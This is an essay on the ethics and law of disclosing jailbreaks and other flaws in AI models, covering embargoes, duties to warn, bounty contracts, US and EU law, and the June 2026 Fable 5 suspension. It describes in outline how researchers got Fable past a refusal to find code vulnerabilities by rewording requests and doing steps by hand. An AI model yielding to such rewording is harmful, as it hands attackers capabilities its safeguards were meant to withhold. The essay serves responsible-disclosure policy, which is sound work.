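A conference's timetable can create an embargo by accident. NeurIPS papers were due on 15 May 2025, and authors received decisions on 18 September. A researcher who reported a flaw on the day of submission would have given the developer 126 days before the decision, and about 200 before the conference in December. But many researchers post their papers online without waiting for reviews. Anyone who wanted to post on 15 May and still give 90 days' notice would have had to contact the developer by mid-February, perhaps before finishing the experiments.

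Researchers get credit for publishing first, so waiting is risky if another team might have found the same flaw. A researcher who misses a submission date may have to wait months for the next one, and may keep the flaw private until then to protect the paper. The public then learns about the flaw later, and the developer gets no extra time to fix it.

Peer review also raises the risk of a leak, because reviewers and organisers see the paper before publication. Authors could lower this risk by leaving working prompts out of the submission and showing them only to reviewers who need to check them.

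Conferences could discourage authors from holding back reports by asking when they found the flaw and when they told the developer. In the ChatGPT training-data case, those dates were 50 days apart.

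## What a person who finds a flaw owes to others

A researcher who hides a flaw for months to protect a paper puts their career ahead of other people's safety. Most people would think that wrong even if no attacker exploited the flaw in the meantime. What the researcher should do instead is less clear, because an announcement can both warn a chatbot's users and help the people who want to harm them. Better estimates of harm would settle part of this question, but people also disagree about what a finder may do to some people to protect others.

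### Who has a stake

Leading security conferences have referred authors to *The Menlo Report* (2012), a guide to ethics in computer research that Kenneally and Dittrich wrote with a working group. The report adapts the principles that US researchers follow in medical and behavioural studies, and asks researchers to start by identifying everyone their work might affect.

A flaw in a public AI model can harm the model's users, who may lose data or rely on false answers. It can also let someone misuse the model to harm other people, for example by writing a scam with a jailbroken chatbot. A leak of memorised data affects still more people, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) raises the question of whether the finder should then tell the model's maker, the owner of the data or the people the data describe, whose interests may conflict.

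The developer needs time to repair the flaw and has a fair claim to an accurate report. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that readers may mistake a finding about a model for proof that its publisher acted maliciously. Other researchers want to check the finding and build on it. Kenneally and Dittrich list even malicious actors as stakeholders, meaning that researchers have to consider what attackers would do with published results, not that anyone owes attackers help.

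Finders have interests too, such as credit, money and a career. Under the principle of beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm), *The Menlo Report* lets researchers weigh risks to individuals against benefits to society, but not against benefits to themselves. A finder's interests can also distort a warning. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. *MedSec/Muddy Waters & The Future Of IoT Security* (Peters, 2016) reports that MedSec joined an investor, Muddy Waters, in betting that St. Jude's shares would fall, and released incomplete data about the flaws. Patients may have learned something they needed to know, but MedSec stood to earn more if the news alarmed people.

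### Warning users without arming attackers

The argument for a duty to warn has four premises:

1. The finder knows about a danger to other people that they don't know about.
2. Some of them could protect themselves if they knew.
3. The finder can tell them at little cost.
4. Anyone who can prevent serious harm to others at little cost ought to do so.

If all four are true, the finder ought to warn those people. The argument is strong for a hospital about to upload patients' records to a chatbot that leaks data, but weak for the scam target, who could do little with the warning.

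The argument against publishing a working method looks similar:

1. Some people would use the method to hurt others.
2. At least some of them don't have it and wouldn't get it soon.
3. Publication would give it to them.
4. Nobody should give others the means of serious harm without a good enough reason.

People who publish a flaw usually say that attackers already know the method, or that they have a good enough reason to publish it anyway. *XOXO* (2025), which describes a flaw in AI coding assistants, makes the second argument. It accepts that attackers might misuse the paper, but argues that nobody can design a defence without knowing how the attack works. The researchers told GitHub, which makes one of the assistants, before publishing, and believe it has since fixed the flaw in its assistant. Their argument justifies giving the details to anyone who builds defences, but it justifies publishing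 them only if the finder can't reach those people privately.

Both sides accept that determined attackers can often rebuild a method that a finder withholds. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) argues for releasing code where appropriate, because attackers will make the time to rebuild it and defenders are short of time. Dark Reading's *An Argument for Coordinated Disclosure of New Exploits* argues instead that, for software, attackers should have to spend that time. The second view is more convincing for jailbreaks, because an attacker can copy a published prompt in seconds, while a defender needs longer to write a filter.

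Professional codes include duties to disclose dangers and to keep information confidential, without ranking them. CERT/CC's guide to disclosure cites a code for system administrators that requires them to reveal unexamined dangers promptly. It also cites the Association for Computing Machinery's code, which tells computing professionals to avoid harm and honour confidentiality.

A finder can often satisfy both duties by separating the warning from the method. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents. The researchers notified the provider of every model they had tested and sent each one a defence. Each notice began a 90-day embargo, which they extended where a fix was under way. The paper prints the defence in full but only one example of each kind of attack. Other researchers can request the complete set after the embargo. The extensions made the deadline flexible, but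 separating the warning from the method would also work under a strict one.

### A device that nobody can repair

If the only reason to warn people is to prevent harm, there is no duty to warn them when a warning wouldn't prevent any. Many people think users still have a right to know, because users should decide for themselves which risks to take. CERT/CC compares disclosure to journalism, which gives people the information they need to make good decisions about their lives.

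In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) invented cases in which consequentialist and duty-based reasoning lead to different answers. Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Duty-based thinkers, such as Immanuel Kant, ask which duties people have to one another and which rights those duties protect.

One of the cases concerns a medical implant that extends patients' lives by an average of ten years. Its maker has gone bankrupt, about 85,000 people in the United States have the device, and doctors are still implanting the remaining stock. Researchers discover a flaw that could seriously harm patients, and nobody can repair it. Kohno and colleagues stipulate that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and that other researchers would learn nothing new from it. The researchers who found it can only tell everyone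 or tell nobody, because the news would leak if they told just the doctors.

A consequentialist would keep quiet, because patients who learned of the flaw might refuse the device or have it removed and lose ten years of life, and those who kept it might live in needless fear. Most patients would also rather not know. On the Kantian analysis, the researchers must tell everyone despite that preference, because patients have a right to informed consent and to make their own choices. Kohno and colleagues don't say which answer is right, and they warn against making a decision first and then looking for a theory to support it.

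The case for silence depends on there being no risk of an attack on the implant and on giving up the implant being disastrous. Flaws in AI models rarely share these features. The nearest AI equivalent is an open-weight model that its developer has abandoned but people still download. Attackers may well exploit a flaw in it, and a company that uses it for customer service can switch to another model without risking anyone's life. A consequentialist would therefore usually favour a warning too.

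A warning can also include reasons not to panic. CenterWatch's *St. Jude cybersecurity vulnerabilities spark medical device hacking debate* quotes an expert who thought that, for patients who need such devices, the benefit of treatment far outweighed the risk of an attack. Patients can make a better decision if they hear this view along with the news of the flaw.

The right to know about a flaw doesn't extend to every detail. A chatbot's users can decide whether to trust it without seeing the prompt that triggers the flaw, just as a patient can consent to an operation without learning how to perform it.

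In *Why Cooperate?*, which concerns software, McLaughlin and Gogan use Kant's ethics to decide whether flaws should be disclosed and consequences to decide when. They conclude that vendors and outside researchers are obliged to inform customers, but that researchers should coordinate with the vendor to avoid putting customers at unnecessary risk. Their argument gives the finder a reason to delay disclosure, but not to withhold it indefinitely.

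### The force of a promise

A finder who agrees to an embargo has made a promise, and the developer may have shared information or planned its repair because of it. If finders broke such promises whenever they thought publishing would do more good, developers would stop relying on these promises, and private cooperation would become much harder.

Kohno and colleagues examine a similar promise. An employee of a software company helps choose papers for a conference and reads a confidential submission about a serious flaw in the company's product. The researchers who wrote it don't want to tell the company until the conference accepts the paper. The employee has promised to keep all submissions secret, and the company's leaders agreed to this beforehand.

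A consequentialist would tell the company about the flaw, because an early repair could protect millions of users and the authors would lose much less. A Kantian would keep the secret, because the employee can't consistently want everyone to break promises of confidentiality when it seems useful, since that would make peer review impossible.

Kohno and colleagues treat duties as absolute for simplicity, but note that other duty-based theories let a more pressing duty override another. Suppose a finder has promised to wait 90 days and learns on day 40 that attackers are stealing a hospital's patient records. Such a theory could allow the finder to warn the hospital early, because the finder made the promise to the developer and the patients never agreed to it. The finder should still tell the developer first, if there is time, and reveal no more than the hospital needs to protect its patients.

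It is better for the finder to negotiate a final date and an exception for active attacks before promising to keep a flaw secret. These terms let the finder warn people without breaking the agreement. A promise to wait "until the flaw is fixed" includes neither term.

### When somebody else does the harm

Suppose a finder posts a jailbreak, and the next day a stranger uses it to write a scam that empties a pensioner's bank account. Blaming the finder may seem unfair, since the stranger chose to commit the crime. *Ethics in Security Vulnerability Research* defends researchers who disclose responsibly and whose own conduct causes no harm. The difficult question is whether publishing a method can itself count as harmful conduct.

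A finder who publishes a flaw can sometimes share the blame when a scammer exploits it. If I post the code to my neighbour's front door and a burglar uses it, the burglar is fully to blame for the burglary, but my neighbour can reasonably blame me as well. The finder's share of the blame does not reduce the scammer's guilt, because blame is not a fixed amount that people divide between them.

How much blame the finder deserves depends on whether misuse was foreseeable, how much easier publication made it, and whether a less dangerous announcement would have served the same purpose. A researcher who publishes an old technique that is already all over social media adds little risk and has a much better excuse than someone who posts a new, ready-to-use prompt to gain followers. Publication may still add risk when attackers already know about a flaw, because, as Kohno and colleagues point out,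 they might feel more comfortable using it once it is public.

Many duty-based thinkers consider silence less serious than publishing a harmful method, because a silent finder gives attackers nothing. A consequentialist would compare only the results. But a finder may be the only person outside the developer who knows that a chatbot leaks medical records, and therefore the hospital's only independent source of warning. A finder who could easily have warned the hospital, and had good reason to think it would act, shares responsibility for what happens to the patients. This applies even more to a finder who was paid to keep quiet.

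A finder doesn't have to contact every user. When research itself puts people at risk and researchers can't notify everyone, *The Menlo Report* suggests notifying service providers or others with the authority and ability to reduce the harm. The same reasoning supports telling an AI model's developer first. *The Menlo Report* also advises researchers to allow for recipients who can't or won't act, so a finder who has waited months for a reply can't assume that someone is protecting the users.

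### When the developer does nothing

Pen Test Partners' *Ethical dilemmas with responsible disclosure* describes a company that made tracker watches for children. The security firm reported a flaw privately, and the company fixed it but ignored advice to get help with its wider security problems. The firm found a related flaw a year later and another the year after that. Publishing would show people how to get children's data, but staying silent would leave the data exposed to anyone who worked out how on their own. The firm adds that the company might take the system offline only after publication, and that nobody could know this in advance.

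The company's neglect makes it more to blame, but the children have done nothing to lose their protection. A finder may therefore publish the flaw because private reports no longer protect the children, but not to punish the company. The finder should first try telling parents and regulators that the watches are unsafe, since this may protect the children without revealing how to reach their data.

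Companies also influence how finders behave. Vera Cherepanova, an ethics columnist, describes a software company whose reporting programme struck researchers as slow and dismissive. After a dispute, one of them released exploit code that put customers at risk. Cherepanova doubts that he alone was at fault, though the company's staff called him the villain. The company is to blame for making it harder to report flaws well, but the researcher is also to blame if he could have pressed his complaint without releasing the code.

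Kohno and colleagues use another series of cases to show how much the developer's character matters. Attackers will discover a flaw in a year if nobody publishes it, or build an attack within three months if somebody does. The company needs six months to make a patch. If it takes security seriously, private reporting leads to a patch before any attack, and both kinds of reasoning favour telling the company first. A different company would ignore the report, sue to stop publication, and start work only when the flaw becomes public or attacks begin. Private reporting would then leave users exposed for six months, compared with three if the researchers publish at once.

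In further versions, the researchers don't know whether the company would neglect the flaw. If we measure harm by months of exposure, private reporting without a date is better only when the chance of neglect is below one half. The finder's own interests can also conflict with those of users. In one version, the company would repair the flaw but use a lawsuit to delay publication for three years, and in another, the lawsuit would keep a doctoral student from graduating. The student's loss is serious, but it is hard to see why users should bear the risk of an attack to prevent it.

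### Whether a strict deadline is fair

The last row of this table shows the cases on the same timeline with a strict three-month deadline added, assuming that no lawsuit stops the finder from publishing.

| What the finder does | Months of exposure if the company starts work at once | Months of exposure if it waits for publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 3 | 3 |
| Reports privately, with no date | 0 | 6 |
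| Reports privately, then publishes after three months | 0 | 3 |

The deadline does at least as well as either alternative with both companies, so the finder doesn't need to know which kind of company it is. But this depends on attackers needing three months to build an attack. If the published flaw is a jailbreak that anyone can use immediately, the deadline exposes the diligent company's users for three months and the neglectful company's users for six. Private reporting with no deadline is better in that case, because it exposes the neglectful company's users for the same six months but doesn't expose the diligent company's users at all. If the diligent company can block the method within three months, the two approaches expose users equally, and the deadline is better if it also makes the neglectful company start sooner.

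A deadline is a threat, as developers sometimes object, but it can still be fair. The developer learns about the flaw before the public does, knows when the finder will publish, and has to do only what it already owes its users. The deadline becomes unfair if the finder asks for money in return for more time, or if the developer has no way to meet it. Volunteers who can't retrain a model in 30 days may still be able to post a warning, so a finder can reasonably expect them to do that.

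But a deadline gives fair warning only to the developer, not to users. If the finder publishes a working method on day 90 and there is still no fix, users face a new risk that they never accepted. Some supporters of strict deadlines could reply with rule utilitarianism, the view that an action can still be right despite doing harm in one case if it follows a rule that produces the best results overall. Making an exception for today's users might encourage developers to delay repairs and leave more users at risk later.

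A Kantian would object that publishing a jailbreak to discipline developers treats today's users merely as a means. Similarly, on the strict duty-based view that Kohno and colleagues describe, the operator in the trolley problem may not kill one person by diverting a runaway trolley, even to save five. Publishing a jailbreak is less certain to hurt anyone, but users can still ask why they should bear a risk so that developers behave better in future.

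A supporter of deadlines can answer that users didn't agree to secrecy either. That is a good reason to publish a warning, which lets people make their own decision, but a poor reason to publish the prompt, which helps attackers. In another version of duty-based ethics, a rule is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might accept some risk in return for faster repairs over many years. Someone targeted by a scam benefits less and, if a public warning would put similar pressure on the developer, could reasonably reject a rule under which the prompt is released.

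A strict date for warning people about a flaw is much easier to defend than a strict date for publishing the prompt that exploits it. The hardest case is a developer that ignores warnings and would act only if the prompt became public. Publishing it might then protect more people than it harms, but the finder would have to justify the risk to those who might get hurt, and the developer's missed deadline would not be enough.

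## Whether unclear law weakens the case for waiting

Even after finders decide what they owe other people, they often can't find out for certain what the law and their contracts allow. Some people argue that developers can't expect patience from finders they might sue. Others argue that finders have no standing to set deadlines for companies. Both arguments depend on the finder's legal risk, which varies with the flaw, the country and any contracts the finder has signed.

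### Testing a model under US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police officer had not broken the Act by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

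A finder who types a jailbreak into a chatbot from an ordinary account has permission to use it, so after Van Buren, breaking the usage policy looks like a weak basis for a charge. Someone who gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's documents faces more legal risk, because those documents are clearly off limits. A finder who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't access anyone else's computer, although the model's licence may restrict the testing.

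In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. By the same reasoning, a finder who reports a flaw and then gets such a letter from the developer might break the law by running the test again, even to check whether the fix works.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. Its policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make products or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money doesn't qualify. The department can withdraw the policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a developer from suing. The definition also fits testing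 a chatbot for data leaks much better than testing it for biased answers. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, had pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI.

Copyright law raises a separate problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, and one already covers security research. Researchers asked for another for "trustworthiness" research on AI, which would have included tests for discriminatory or explicit output, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024).

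The NTIA, a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, favoured enabling such research, and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, also backed the request. The council and a group of academics argued in *Ex Parte Letter Class 4* (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024) that unclear legal protection was likely to discourage good-faith work, and cited the large number of people who had signed an open letter about the issue. The signatures show that many researchers were worried, but they don't show how much research anyone gave up.

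In October 2024 the Librarian refused the exemption. Levy reports in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that an exemption from copyright law was judged unhelpful because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the decision took no position on the research, which fell outside section 1201.

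The refusal therefore didn't make AI research illegal. If the Copyright Office is right, a researcher who loses an account for testing a chatbot doesn't have a copyright problem, and copyright law can't help them. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

A later federal executive order, issued on 2 June 2026, did little for outside finders. It asked for a voluntary system in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). It also set up a clearinghouse where agencies share information about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to join it. Neither measure addresses whether a developer can sue the person who found a flaw.

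### European duties and a Belgian safe harbour

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. From December 2027, manufacturers must also repair vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for coordinated disclosure.

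None of these duties falls on the finder. The reporting duty also doesn't apply to flaws that nobody has exploited, as is the case for most flaws when a finder first reports them. A chatbot that people use only through a website may be outside the Act, because the Act covers remote services mainly when a product needs them to work. Open-weight models shared without commercial activity are probably outside it as well.

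Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Longpre and colleagues cite it as an early example of mandatory incident reporting. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it has led to harm such as a death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a jailbreak that a finder reports before anyone misuses it would rarely qualify.

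Under Belgium's 2024 cybersecurity law, a person who looks for vulnerabilities without permission doesn't commit a hacking offence if they meet certain conditions. They must not intend to defraud or cause harm, and must do only what is needed to confirm and report the vulnerability. They must send a first notice to the organisation responsible and to the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full notice within 72 hours. They may publish only if the centre agrees.

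That last condition is a problem for supporters of strict deadlines. A finder in Belgium who publishes on day 90 because the developer has done nothing loses the protection unless the centre has agreed to publication. The law removes much of the finder's legal risk, but it also takes away their control over when to publish. It was written for vulnerabilities in computer systems, so it probably covers a chatbot that leaks files, but it is unclear whether it covers a jailbreak that produces harmful text.

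### What finders sign

For many finders, contracts matter more than criminal law. Probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and the usual penalty is losing the account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban can end a research project immediately, without legal proceedings, and prevent the finder from checking whether the developer has fixed the flaw.

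Bug-bounty programmes give researchers permission to test but may take away their right to publish. To report a jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through OpenAI's or Anthropic's programme, a researcher must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades the report by criteria the researcher can't see. Publication needs the company's consent, and this requirement has no end date, so a researcher who signs can't set a disclosure deadline.

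It is also unclear whether these agreements let a finder tell a second company about a flaw. Suppose someone reports a jailbreak under Company A's programme and then discovers that it works on Company B's model. Telling B might break the agreement with A, but B's users remain exposed until B finds out. The finder can ask A for permission, but A may not answer. Anthropic solved this problem for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 by stating that finders may report them to other affected companies, so adding one sentence to a programme's rules seems to be enough to fix it.

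Some skilled testers refuse to sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 but thought the agreement was too much to ask. Other users objected that people who signed had no recourse if the company rejected their report. Forum comments don't show how many testers stay away, and those who sign have less reason to complain in public.

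A voluntary safe harbour removes part of the legal risk. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, an organisation that adopts one authorises good-faith researchers to test its systems and promises not to take legal action against them. This helps in particular with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which doesn't criminalise authorised access. HackerOne introduced its version for ordinary software in 2022 and has since added one for AI research.

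A safe harbour binds only the organisation that adopts it, so it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or another company from suing if its data turns up during a test. It also doesn't change what a programme covers, so jailbreaks stay excluded if the developer has excluded them, as Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have.

No company can authorise the possession of child sexual abuse material. US federal law has no general exception for research, only a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. A finder who gets an image generator to produce such material and saves the results as proof may therefore commit a far more serious offence than any involved in the testing. Of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave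 finders guidance on this.

### An embargo that binds only one side

The first argument against waiting is about fairness. A finder who reports a flaw privately reveals their name to the developer and admits to having tested the model, perhaps against the developer's rules. Unless the developer has adopted a safe harbour, it hasn't promised not to use that information against the finder. It usually hasn't promised to reply or fix the flaw either. An embargo on these terms binds only the finder, so on this view the finder has no obligation to keep it.

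The description is mostly accurate, at least for jailbreaks reported outside a formal programme. The legal risk is harder to judge because Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe bans, confidentiality terms and fear of legal action, but cite no case in which a developer sued someone for reporting a jailbreak in good faith. Even a small risk can deter a student who can't afford a lawyer.

The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because the embargo protects users, who have no say in the developer's terms. Most of the legal risk also comes from having tested the model and being identified, rather than from waiting. Someone who publishes a jailbreak under their own name on the first day takes the same risk and may add to it. The Justice Department's policy protects research designed to avoid harm, and a prosecutor could reasonably ask how posting a working method was meant to do that.

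| What the finder does | Does the developer learn the finder's name? | Effect on a claim of good faith | Who controls the publication date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports privately under their own name | Yes | Helps | The finder, unless a contract says otherwise |
| Joins a confidential bounty programme | Yes | Helps, and testing within the rules is authorised | The developer |
| Reports anonymously through CERT/CC | Not from the report | Helps | CERT/CC, normally after 45 days |
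| Publishes at once under their own name | Yes | Hurts if the method is dangerous | The finder |
| Publishes at once anonymously | Not from the post | Hurts if the method is dangerous | The finder |

For a finder worried mainly about the law, reporting through a coordinator looks better than publishing at once. CERT/CC is one of the three systems in the survey by Longpre and colleagues that accept anonymous reports. It has a standing deadline, so the finder doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill. But it can't grant immunity, and it may change the deadline. The developer of a hosted model may also be able to identify the finder from the account used to send the test prompts.

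It is fair for the finder to ask for something in return for waiting. For example, a finder could offer to keep a flaw secret for 45 days if the developer acknowledges the report within a week and promises not to sue, and say that they will otherwise send the report to CERT/CC. A developer that refuses both requests has a much weaker complaint if the finder later publishes a warning. The finder shouldn't ask for money, because that would make the offer look like extortion.

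### Whether a finder needs authority

The second argument is against deadlines. No legislature or court gave Google's researchers, let alone one person with a chatbot account, the power to decide how long another company may take to repair its product, and the developer never agreed to the date. According to this argument, if an embargo is unjustified because the developer owes nothing in return, a strict deadline is also unjustified because nobody had the authority to impose it.

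A finder doesn't need legal authority over the developer to set a 90-day deadline. The deadline only says when the finder will use the freedom to speak publicly about the flaw, and it doesn't order the developer to do anything by then. Newspapers do much the same when they give a company until five o'clock to comment on a story, and nobody thinks they need a statute for it. A contract may restrict the finder's freedom to speak, and some disclosures may be illegal in themselves, but the developer has to point to one of those limits.

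The argument also applies to the developers' rule, because nobody has authority to order a finder to wait for a repair unless the finder has signed a contract or local law requires it. If a lack of authority defeated every rule about timing, it would defeat both the developers' rule and the finders', and people would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as which one protects users better.

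Another reply comes from the history of ordinary software, where private policies came long before legislation. Rain forest puppy and CERT/CC published their rules in 2000, and Google's Project Zero has worked with a 90-day limit since it began in 2014. The Justice Department's policy followed in 2022 and the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024. By then coordinated disclosure was familiar enough that the EU could simply require manufacturers to have a policy for it.

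Lawmakers have not endorsed strict deadlines in the same way. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't tell finders when they may publish, and the Belgian law lets an agency veto publication. Software researchers also worked under the threat of lawsuits in the early years, while the norms were forming. The history of software disclosure shows that finders and developers can develop workable rules without waiting for a law, but it doesn't show that the rules were fair to everyone in the meantime.

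A badly written law can be worse than none. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, recalls in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that in 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added "intrusion software" to their control list. The wording was so broad that it accidentally covered disclosing vulnerabilities and coordinating defences. Moussouris was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions.

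### What a law would have to settle

To address the complaint that embargoes are one-sided, a law would have to protect researchers and place duties on developers. It would protect good-faith testing from criminal charges and lawsuits, and define a flaw broadly enough to include harmful or biased answers. It would stop developers from banning researchers merely for reporting a flaw. Contracts could no longer prevent a finder from telling a coordinator, the government or another affected developer. Developers would have to acknowledge a report within days and say by a certain date what they intended to do about it.

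Existing laws each provide part of this. The Belgian statute protects the finder but doesn't require an AI developer to repair a jailbreak. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to repair vulnerabilities, but it doesn't protect the finder from prosecution. A law that only added a safe harbour would make reporting safer, but finders might still never get an answer.

Settling the question of authority would require different provisions. A law would have to set a default publication date or name a body that sets one, list the exceptions, and specify who can grant an extension and how quickly someone can appeal. It should have separate rules for the public warning and the working method, because the reasons for publishing them are so different. Clear law wouldn't necessarily favour strict deadlines, since legislators could write a 90-day rule or, like Belgium, let an agency decide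 each case.

Illegal material would need its own rule, perhaps a licence for named organisations to test for it, since a general exception for anyone claiming to do research would be easy to abuse.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government set its own deadline over a privately reported jailbreak. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before the launch.

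Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Moussouris, who said the researchers had given the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for the flaws, but did similar work when the researchers asked differently and carried out several steps by hand.

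Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

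At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that forbade it to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

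The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

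An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises a similar doubt about whether letting a foreigner use Fable "releases" any technology to that person. No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

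Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to named organisations. The letter said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique.

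Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing the department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable's users regained access on 1 July. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

### What the two sides dispute

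Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether Amazon had found anything serious. Officials said the method unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic called it a narrow, borderline case and reported that weaker models could do the same work. Moussouris denies that it was a bypass at all, arguing that defenders need a model that can find and repair flaws in code. Independent researchers who examined the report also concluded that Amazon had not fully jailbroken the model, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*.

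This evidence favours Anthropic, though less strongly than the number of experts on its side suggests. Anthropic chose to show the report to Moussouris. About a hundred security experts signed a letter against the order, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, but Moussouris wrote that colleagues who shared her view had not yet read the report. Anthropic admits that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government hasn't published an analysis that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

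The two sides also disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to respond. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic's side says the 90-minute demand came without details of the threat, and that the government later described its evidence only verbally. Both accounts come mainly from unnamed people with a reputation to protect, and no published record of the calls shows which is correct.

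The basis of the decision is also uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban, unless officials thought that even very strong safeguards left too much risk in a model this capable.

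### Private reports without an agreed procedure

If Herrera and Nolan's account is right, Amazon began as coordinated disclosure recommends, by telling the developer first and not publishing the method. Many proposals for disclosing AI flaws also include telling the government. But nobody had agreed on how to judge the severity of a jailbreak, how long the developer should have to respond, or what the government would do with a report. Anthropic and its partners proposed a severity scale only afterwards. Three days after the launch, every customer lost the model, including defenders who were using it to repair software.

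The case is weak evidence about public deadlines, because Amazon didn't set one, but it is evidence against the idea that private reporting is always the orderly choice. Secrecy also made the dispute harder to settle, because hardly anyone else had read the report that each side was describing. A coordinator with no stake in the outcome could have run Amazon's tests on other models and sent both sides the same written result. The government might have ignored that result, but Congress and the public could have checked the order against it.

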